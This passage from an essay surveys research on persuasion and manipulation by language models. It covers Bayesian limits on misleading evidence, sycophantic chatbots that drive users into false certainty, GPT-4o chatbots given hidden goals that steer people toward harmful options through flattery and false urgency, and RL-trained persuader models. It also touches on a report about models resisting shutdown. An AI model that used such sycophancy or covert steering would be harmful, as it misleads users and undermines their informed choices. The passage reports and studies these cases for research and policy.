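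Now add this up over all such evidence. The probabilities on the right sum to at most $p$, since $H$ is true in all of those cases. Dividing by $1-p$, the probability that $H$ is false, gives

$$P(\text{credence reaches }c\mid H\text{ is false})\le\frac{p(1-c)}{c(1-p)}.$$

For the judge, $p$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.5, so the limit is three-sevenths. This is exactly the share of innocent defendants she convicts, so the prosecutor's investigation misleads her as often as any investigation could. With $p=0.01$ and $c=0.95$, the limit is about 1 in 1,900. For a reader who starts at even odds, with the same $c$, the limit is much higher, about 1 in 19.

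The statistician D. Kerridge published a bound of this kind in 1963. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, fills in the missing steps and stresses that the bound holds however the persuader decides when to stop. A persuader who plans to stop once the reader is 95% sure of a falsehood may never reach that point. With ordinary significance tests, by contrast, an experimenter who checks his p-value after every observation can eventually get one as small as he wants and stop there.

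*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to cover readers who check their credence continually. The Bayes factor is the probability of all the evidence so far if $H$ is true, divided by its probability if $H$ is false. When $H$ is false, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches $K$ is at most $1/K$, however long the evidence keeps coming. Raising credence in $H$ from 0.01 to 0.95 takes a Bayes factor of $99\times19=1{,}881$, so the chance of this happening when $H$ is false is again at most about 1 in 1,900.

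So no persuader can reliably convince a reader like this of whatever he chooses. But the bound applies only to one claim and one reader at a time. A persuader who doesn't care which falsehood she believes could try 10,000 of them, each with a prior of 0.01, and might get about five accepted. Or he could try one such falsehood on a million such readers and might convince about 530. The bound also assumes that the reader is right about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, including how likely this persuader is to show it to her.

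### When the persuader selects the evidence

A coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and a reader thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. A persuader wants her to think it is biased. The coin is actually fair, so he gets about 50 heads in 100 tosses. He shows her only ten of those heads.

A naive reader treats the ten heads as ten tosses in a row. Each head is 1.5 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58, so her credence that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 98%. A more careful reader knows that he made 100 tosses and would have shown her ten heads whether or not the coin was biased. Either coin almost always produces at least ten heads in 100 tosses, so she learns almost nothing from seeing ten and stays near 50%.

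The persuader has forged no evidence, but he has searched for it by producing many tosses and keeping the ones that helped him. The bound also fails, because the naive reader is wrong about how he produced the evidence. It takes 19 heads to bring her from 0.01 to above 0.95, and a fair coin gives 19 heads in about 38 tosses. He can therefore persuade her almost whenever he wants, though under the bound this should happen at most once in 1,900 times.

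Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a persuader that doesn't favor any conclusion of its own. A user starts undecided about a yes-or-no question. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and a chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. The chatbot then replies either impartially, by reporting one of the two at random, or sycophantically, by saying whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, whether true or false.

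When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users who took the chatbot to be impartial became at least 99% sure of the false answer. The chatbot's replies contained no information about the truth, so these users ended up believing whichever answer they first favored. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made false certainty less common, but sycophancy still raised the rate, because the chatbot could select which true evidence to present.

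Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, and tried to estimate how often it did, were much safer. A chatbot that flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled them more often than an impartial one would have. When it flattered them more often than that, they noticed and stopped trusting its replies. Flattery was harder to detect, and misled them more often, when the chatbot selected true statements than when it made things up.

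The paper's title makes the result sound worse for ideal reasoners than it is. The users who go wrong half the time do their arithmetic perfectly but have a false belief about the chatbot. The bound holds for the informed users, whose picture of the chatbot is correct. They start at even odds, so their chance of becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery they considered possible. The chance can be higher at a particular rate.

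### Learning from what the persuader leaves out

In the coin example, a biased coin would have given the persuader about 75 heads. If he was free to show all of them, the reader could also ask why he showed only ten.

Economists worked out in the 1980s how much a reader can gain by asking this. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces the subject with a furnace salesman whose chart shows how little one model will cost to own. Suppose that furnaces have certified ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each seller can show his certificate or keep quiet. If buyers assume that a quiet seller has an average furnace, rated 3, then sellers of 4s and 5s will show their certificates. The furnaces of quiet sellers now average 2, so sellers of 3s show theirs. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers of 2s do the same. Only sellers of 1s still keep quiet, so buyers are right to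 assume that a quiet seller's furnace is rated 1.

Economists call this unravelling. A sceptical buyer gets all the information out of the sellers even though they would all like to mislead her. This works only if a seller cannot forge a certificate and can show a real one at no cost, and if the buyer knows that he has one and which way he wants to push her. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a strategically sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing sources. If she is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

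Unravelling stops if some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of them never had their furnaces tested. Sellers of 1s and 2s can hide among them, because the furnaces of all quiet sellers average about 2.6, which is better than a 2. Costs also prevent full disclosure. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding a second persuader can leave the reader worse off, even if the two persuaders want opposite things. A persuader who keeps quiet to save money knows that the reader will think too poorly of his case. If someone else is also giving her evidence, he expects that evidence, on average, to bring her closer to the truth, so he has less reason to pay for disclosure himself. When hiding evidence is what costs money, as with fines for concealment, a second persuader makes the first disclose more.

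Real readers are often not sceptical enough for this to work. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were too trusting about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback.

### When the persuader supplies the interpretation

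So far the reader has worked out for herself what the evidence means, but a persuader can also offer her an account of it, which specifies how likely the data would be under each hypothesis. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies readers who already have the data and adopt whichever account makes the data most probable.

This gives the reader some protection, because an account that makes the data probable overall can't move her far. If it gives the data probability $f$, it can raise her credence in any hypothesis from $p$ to at most $p/f$. An account under which the data had a 50% chance can therefore at most double her credence. To take her from 0.01 to 0.95, an account would have to give the data a probability of about 1% or less, and a rival account that fitted the data better would be preferred.

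A true account can also fit the data badly. If a share price is equally likely to rise or fall each day, the true account gives any particular sequence of 20 daily moves a probability of about one in a million. Someone who invents a pattern afterwards can easily give the sequence a higher probability. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that readers who know the true account can be most misled when it fits badly. Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily help, because it pushes them towards accounts that fit the data so well that readers learn little from the data.

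A persuader can also offer interpretations in advance. A candidate might tell his supporters that a win will prove his popularity and a loss will prove that the count was rigged. Whatever happens, they will be surer that he is the rightful winner. Aina's *Tailored Stories* analyses persuaders who offer several interpretations before they know what the evidence will be. People who then adopt whichever one best fits the evidence can end up more confident on average than they were at the start, which can't happen to someone who updates correctly.

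Stories may also keep influencing beliefs after they are refuted. In online experiments, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (*Learning From False Stories*, 2026) found that false stories had a substantial effect on people's beliefs, while false numbers had little or none.

### Readers who cannot check every step

Hu's example of flowers on graves shows that real readers, unlike an ideal Bayesian, don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. A text can therefore change their minds without giving them any new facts. The persuader chooses which consequences to point out, and a reader should allow for that choice just as she should for the missing tosses. She may not be able to, because she would have to judge what a persuader cleverer than herself could have come up with if his claim were false.

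Long arguments make this worse. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 300-step argument has less than a 5% chance of being right throughout. A reader who checks a dozen steps may find nothing wrong and accept the conclusion.

Search can make a seemingly flawless argument almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a persuader can always produce an argument for a true claim in which a reasoner finds no mistake, but each attempt to argue for a false claim has only a 1% chance of producing one. If he made one attempt, finding no mistake should multiply her odds that the claim is true by 100. If he made 500 attempts and showed her the best, he would have more than a 99% chance of finding a seemingly flawless argument for a false claim, so her odds should hardly change. She could be reading the same text in both cases, so she needs to know how many attempts he made.

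A language model can easily make 500 attempts, and it can also learn which facts to bring up. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built persuasion tasks around Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory and rewarded a small model when it shifted another model's stance. The small model came to perform comparably to much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of reader model. The prosecutor must commit to an investigation before he knows the result, but this persuader had access to the truth before it wrote, so the theory's guarantee about average belief need not hold.

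Language models are not ideal readers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as they reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated how strongly each one seemed to believe its answer as the reasoning went on. If a reasoner updates correctly, its starting credence should not predict which way that credence will move. But in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Telling them to think critically made little difference on average.

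Growing more confident would be an improvement if the models' first answers were too cautious, but on the forecasting questions a stronger tendency to do so went with less accurate predictions. The tests used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer ones have since overtaken, and these models were mostly responding to their own arguments.

### Refusing to be argued with

One way to deal with arguments you can't check is to ignore them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes coming to this view after reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously right, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander went on to read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he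 couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors even when a new theory of the Bronze Age makes complete sense to him.

He calls this the correct Bayesian response because, if false arguments sound as good as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way." The reader is in this situation after 500 attempts. The response is exactly right only if false claims have convincing arguments as often as true ones do. If false claims have them half as often, a convincing argument should still double her odds that the claim is true.

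Alexander mostly reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive subjects he knows little about, but he thinks most people should use it much more widely, because a clever talker could otherwise argue them into anything. People who use it can't learn from good arguments either. Someone who grew up among astrologers, for example, will find the claim that astrology doesn't work weird and reject it. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believers in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

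The policy makes most sense when the reader can't check an argument and the persuader may have searched for it. It is wasteful when the argument is a short proof she can follow line by line, or a theory whose prediction she can check next week.

### Persuasion by good offers

A reader who refuses to discuss the Bronze Age may still listen to someone who can get her a better job. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks most real persuasion works like this, because the easiest way to get someone to act is to find something that is in her interest and show her true evidence that it is. An AI that was much better than people at finding actions that benefit both sides would be superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone, so Binder treats rational persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be.

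Two parties can make only so many useful deals with each other. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange exchanges among them and keep part of the gain, as a market maker in shares profits from the gap between buying and selling prices. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job had little formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap them for seats they valued more, which left them owing him favours. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but traded with him anyway.

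The argument about scale is a good one. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion, before counting deals that involve three or more. No human broker could look through that many. The limits on the prosecutor also wouldn't apply to Binder's persuader, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can't pay the reader or change what her choices are worth to her, and Binder's does.

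An AI that made people offers would still not have a method that works on everyone. Like the threat to the shopkeeper, an offer can change what someone does without changing what she believes, and it works only if it is good enough for her. Johnson's influence also depended on what he could deliver. Binder answers that an AI could solve many people's problems directly with its own knowledge, but it would need money or contacts for the rest.

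The argument's weaker assumption is that people can tell which offers are good. Suppose a reader's estimates of what offers are worth are typically off by $100 in either direction, and a persuader who can predict her estimates has 1,000 worthless offers. He can pick the one she overrates most, which will seem to her to be worth about $320. An ideal Bayesian would allow for this, but most people would just see a good deal. The persuasion is then no longer purely rational, even if everything the persuader says is true. Binder suggests that people might have an AI of their own to compare offers and negotiate for them, but he doubts that competition would stay even, since an AI that found slightly better deals could use the money and influence to get further ahead.

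Existing experiments don't test the claim directly. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes two prominent 2025 studies in which conversations with models changed people's political views. Those studies measured people's stated beliefs on a 100-point scale, not whether a model could find them a deal worth taking. Binder's case for superhuman persuasion is plausible, but it rests on an argument about search and the example of one very effective senator.

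If he is right, updating correctly does little to protect people from the danger that worries him most. Each person may gain from her own deal and still wish the AI were not becoming so powerful. If she refuses, she loses the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

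## What separates rational persuasion from manipulation?

A persuader can search a thousand worthless offers for the one a reader overrates, then sell it to her without lying. Many people would still say that he manipulated her. Why this counts as manipulation matters for search, because a program that keeps whatever persuades will keep manipulative texts along with sound ones unless someone can specify the difference.

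The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts from ordinary cases in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants and isn't willing to force her. He might instead charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, warn that her friends will scorn her, or get her to doubt her own judgment. People call all of these tactics manipulation. A good account of manipulation should cover them and exclude honest argument.

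### Accounts of manipulation and their counterexamples

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason leaves out Irving's tactics, because Tonya feels guilty, thinks about it and decides. The definition would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice sending someone out to buy a cola. Widening the definition to any influence that isn't rational would cover too much. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, and one day's clothes are poor evidence of how he will work all year, yet few would say he is manipulating the panel.

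Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate because he knows more patients will then agree to the operation, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since they know what he is doing and what he wants.

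Robert Noggle argues that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to lead someone into a mistake, which can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention to something that matters less. Iago does this when he fills Othello with baseless suspicion. This account also has trouble with pressure, because a boy who smokes to keep his friends may be right that they would otherwise drop him. In 2025 Noggle extended his account by arguing that pressure works when people act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. That may be true of the boy, but parents who buy the phone to get some peace may have judged well.

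The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. This allows for degrees, which seems right. But a passenger who screams "Stop!" gives the driver no time to reflect and hasn't manipulated her. An investor can also be manipulated despite spending a weekend reflecting, if a fund chose the figures she studied to mislead her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

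Noggle's account is hard to apply to language models because his manipulator is trying to produce a faulty state of mind, and most people think that AI systems don't intend anything. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats unintended manipulation as a threat that may be much greater than deliberate misuse. For example, a program that tries many messages and keeps the ones that sell could end up frightening customers, though neither the program nor its owner intended to.

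Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, avoids this problem by looking only at a text's effect on its reader. A text is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. It is manipulative if it does the same to her choices. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well, so researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude.

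Tarsney's definition differs from ordinary usage. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving makes her feel guilty enough to stay away. Most people would say that he manipulated her, even if they think he was right to. Under Tarsney's definition he didn't, because on reflection she would endorse the choice. But Tarsney is proposing a standard for AI systems, where it helps that the definition doesn't require anyone to decide what a model intends.

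### Only true facts, chosen one-sidedly

A carmaker's chatbot tells a buyer, truthfully, that the company's car won a safety award. It doesn't mention that a rival's car won one from a more credible organisation. The buyer thinks carefully about this, so nothing bypasses her reason, and she knows who runs the chatbot. On Noggle's account, the chatbot may still have tricked her by fixing her attention on the less important award. On Tarsney's account, it deceived her if she would have been less impressed with the car after seeing the full record.

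A defence lawyer is just as one-sided, but few people think she manipulates the jury. The jurors know her job, and the prosecutor will tell them what she leaves out. One-sided selection seems to become manipulative when the reader can't allow for it, as with the reader who saw ten heads and didn't know about the other ninety tosses. Tarsney thinks people tolerate a good deal of selective truth from one another because they expect it and are roughly equal in skill. A model could be much more skilful than its readers, so he wants a stricter rule for AI.

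His own rule shares a problem he finds in standards based on what a reader ought to believe. He objects that those standards could let a system hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to convince people, correctly, that the vaccine is safe. But if a reader would reach that conclusion anyway after studying all the evidence, hiding some of it moves her towards the belief she would endorse, so the concealment also passes his test when judged by her belief about the vaccine's safety.

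### More claims than a reader can check

Suppose a chatbot makes 25 factual claims in ten minutes, five of them false, and the reader has time to check three. The chance that she finds nothing wrong is

$$\frac{20\times19\times18}{25\times24\times23}\approx 50\%.$$

If she then trusts the other 22, she accepts all five falsehoods.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, consider a more extreme version, in which someone argues in technical terms that the reader can't understand. They call this "manipulation masked as rational persuasion", even if the argument is good. That seems right when the persuader uses jargon to stop the reader from judging for herself. But not every claim she can't check is manipulative, or doctors and encyclopedias would be manipulating nearly everyone. It is reasonable to believe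 them if they would probably have said something different had the facts been different.

Models persuade people partly by giving them a lot of facts. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that, in a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to the individual made little difference. Stafford thinks this speaks well of human reason, because people changed their minds when a model gave them facts and evidence, as a reasonable person should.

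Stafford is right that this is better than finding that flattery works best. But people may respond to factual claims without screening out the false ones, and in these experiments false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Simon says persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. A reader facing 25 claims in ten minutes can inspect very few of them. So the finding supports Stafford's view that people listen to evidence, but gives little reason to think they can tell it from claims that only look like evidence.

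### A sound argument, sent because it works

A blood bank tests forty appeals and sends out the one that brings in the most donors. The winning appeal happens to be a sound argument, but the bank would have sent a bad argument if it had brought in more.

The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". By that description, the bank is a manipulator. Michael Klenk would probably agree, since he thinks people manipulate when they don't care whether their method of influence shows the target real reasons. Tarsney would disagree, because the donors have a good argument and would endorse their decision on reflection.

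The donors have no reason to object to this text, but they have reason to distrust the bank's method, because the next winning appeal may be unsound, and anyone who can't check it will have no warning.

### What a score based on belief change leaves out

A search that rewards belief change applies the blood bank's method to more candidates. For each text, the program records a reader's belief before, $b_0$, and after, $b_1$, and keeps the texts with the largest $b_1-b_0$. An honest argument and a fabricated statistic that both move her from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale get the same score. More readers or more precise measurements would not distinguish the two texts, because $b_0$ and $b_1$ measure only belief, not whether the text is honest.

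The missing number is the belief she would hold on informed reflection, which we can call $r$. Tarsney proposes comparing all three. One simple way to combine them is

$$G=|b_0-r|-|b_1-r|,$$

which is positive if the text brings the reader closer to her reflective belief. In each row below, the text moves her from 40 to 60.

| Belief on informed reflection ($r$) | Belief change | $G$ |
|---|---:|---:|
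| 70 | +20 | +20 |
| 45 | +20 | −10 |
| 20 | +20 | −20 |

In the middle row, the text moves her belief in the right direction but much too far. A search that rewarded $G$ would reject this text, while a search that rewarded belief change would score all three texts equally.

To estimate $r$, researchers would have to give people the public evidence and plenty of time. Those people should not have read the text first, because it might affect their conclusions too. Tarsney thinks testing a single model properly would take thousands of hours of work. Developers can easily make new variants, so he considers it completely infeasible to test each one this way. He suggests doing the slow work once per generation of models, to train separate AI systems that flag misleading texts and supply the missing context.

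Even with a perfect estimate of $r$, a text that frightens someone into a true belief gets a high $G$. A score that ruled out such influence would also have to depend on how the program persuades, for example on whether it persuades people of false claims as easily as true ones.

### What happened when a model had a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person faced three imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Every situation had three harmful options and one good one, which the researchers had decided beforehand was the best choice. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and one with a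 low price but recurring fees.

Participants rated the options, talked with their chatbot for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral chatbot was meant to help them. The manipulative one had a secret target among the harmful options, and its instructions offered 100 points for getting the person to choose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third chatbot had the same goal as the manipulative one and also a list of established manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. All three had some information about the participant's personality.

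| Chatbot | Financial: shifted to a harmful option | Financial: shifted to the good option | Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional: shifted to the good option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal more than doubled shifts to harmful options in financial decisions and more than tripled them in emotional ones, though these shifts could include switches from one harmful option to another. Adding the list of tactics didn't increase the shifts further, so an operator may only need to tell a model what to sell, without knowing how to manipulate people.

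Sabour and colleagues found that the chatbot with the list of tactics fabricated information in only 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones. It more often got people to imagine how happy the target option would make them, or steered them away from its drawbacks. A fact-checker would have missed most of this, and most participants missed it too. More than three-quarters of those who talked with a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. In the financial conversations, only 13.2% of those whose chatbot had just a hidden goal, and 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had the tactics, mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, though nobody had asked them directly.

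The purchases were imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money. The researchers also decided which option was best, so they measured how far participants were from the researchers' judgment, not from what each participant would have endorsed on reflection. This difference matters little for a product that may not exist, but it matters more for how best to handle a quarrel with a friend.

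### How companies and the law draw the line

El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to be able to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation before knowing what harm a text would do. Both can cause outcome harms, which come from what the reader ends up believing or doing. For example, someone might give good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. Only manipulation causes process harms, which come from the way the text influences the reader, by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts.

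They then ranked six mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering and gaslighting, rank highest. Seeming human, building rapport and arranging the choices, which includes cherry-picking, rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because it can give someone a relevant reason, such as telling a hurried traveller that the train is faster. The list is easier to apply than a definition, but a developer still has to judge when rapport or cherry-picking goes too far.

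In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the new threshold, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the threshold applies to people using a model to manipulate others, not to a model that does so unprompted.

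*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked with the model, which had a secret goal of pushing them one way. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in half of the conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other half.

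In the policy conversations, a second model checked the replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed people's policy views and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. On other topics, though, telling the model to manipulate helped it strengthen people's existing views about investments and reverse their views about supplements.

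So the number of manipulative tactics a model uses does not reliably predict how much it will influence people. But measuring that influence directly does not separate manipulation from rational persuasion, because a model that convinced people with excellent evidence would also score highly. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, made persuasion one of four risk categories and didn't separate manipulation from good argument. The category's highest risk level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category because it didn't fit the framework's new definition of severe harm, which meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now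 relies on rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion may well need different safeguards from biological weapons, but dropping the category also removed a threshold that would have required OpenAI to act before releasing a very persuasive model.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide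 turnover, whichever is higher.

The company need not have intended the harm, so a search that nobody designed to manipulate could still be illegal. But the harm must be significant, which excludes much of what the experiments measured. A person who buys one overpriced fitness tracker on a chatbot's advice probably hasn't been harmed enough. Under the Act's recitals, harm that builds up over time counts, but common and lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A carmaker's chatbot that mentions only the carmaker's own safety award is therefore probably legal.

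## How far do language models move people, and how many people?

Testing the claim that some text compels nearly every human requires counting the people it persuades. Most experiments instead report a persuasive effect, which is the average agreement among people exposed to the persuasion minus the average in a control group, in points on a 100-point scale. An effect of 14 points is large, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

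In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report both how far people moved and how many moved. They ran four experiments with 6,923 readers and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plan for each one before collecting data.

### Models against experts

In the first three experiments, each volunteer rated a stance on a UK policy, chatted about it by text and rated it again. The chat partner was either a language model or a person, and volunteers weren't told which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by giving information, because an earlier study of persuasion methods had found that this worked best.

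The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 debaters from world championships and 19 professional canvassers. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, the models moved readers 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, and the debaters moved them about 8 points further. In the third, the canvassers moved readers 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models did. The models were more persuasive than people on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

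After a correction for luck, even the best individual debater scored 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, so an ordinary debater could score highly by chance. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore pulled each person's score towards the group average. Without this correction, three of the 318 scores were above the models' by more than the usual margin for chance, but about 16 would have been that high by luck if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the models.

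People can report agreement on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Readers talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser, while a control group talked about something else. All the readers could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by just under 7p, and the model increased it by 21p. Most of the model's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of readers who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers.

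Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, objects that people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations. This objection is fair, and a canvasser used to talking face to face may also lose some skill in a text chat.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the reader, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 4.5 checkable factual claims per conversation, up from about three. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

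Hackenburg and colleagues also made some of the models write at roughly a debater's length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |
| Slowed model | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 8 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |

The slowed model and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The models' lead over the best human group therefore depended on how much the models could write in the time available, so limiting message length is one possible safeguard.

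### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead comes from the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation and the slowed ones about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Because these figures describe group averages, the number of claims would predict much less well how far one reader moved.

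Readers seemed to barely notice when a persuader made inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and readers' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Readers' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely linked to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

The experiments don't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the reader's confidence. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular reader, in which case the persuader is doing a crude search for that argument during the conversation. Readers might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong and hardly weigh the individual claims. If so, trivial claims should work about as well as good ones. But if a single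 argument persuades each reader, a persuader who knew which one it was could leave out the rest.

The number of claims may not be the whole explanation either. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned length and speed, and the number of claims fell as a result. But slowing a model also gives readers more time to think of objections, and readers rated the slowed models 7.5 points higher for seeming human.

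Whether a model seems human could matter because people argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies often said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. If readers in the UK experiments recognized the fast models as AI, some of those models' advantage may have come from readers who didn't bother to object.

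The slowed models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them, which also suggests that something else is involved. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims well, or did something useful that nobody counted. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people and models at the same number of claims, with the slowed models included, people were 1.4 points ahead, although that could be chance. Still, the human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

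### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. Most of the effect had disappeared among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who rated their policies again.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

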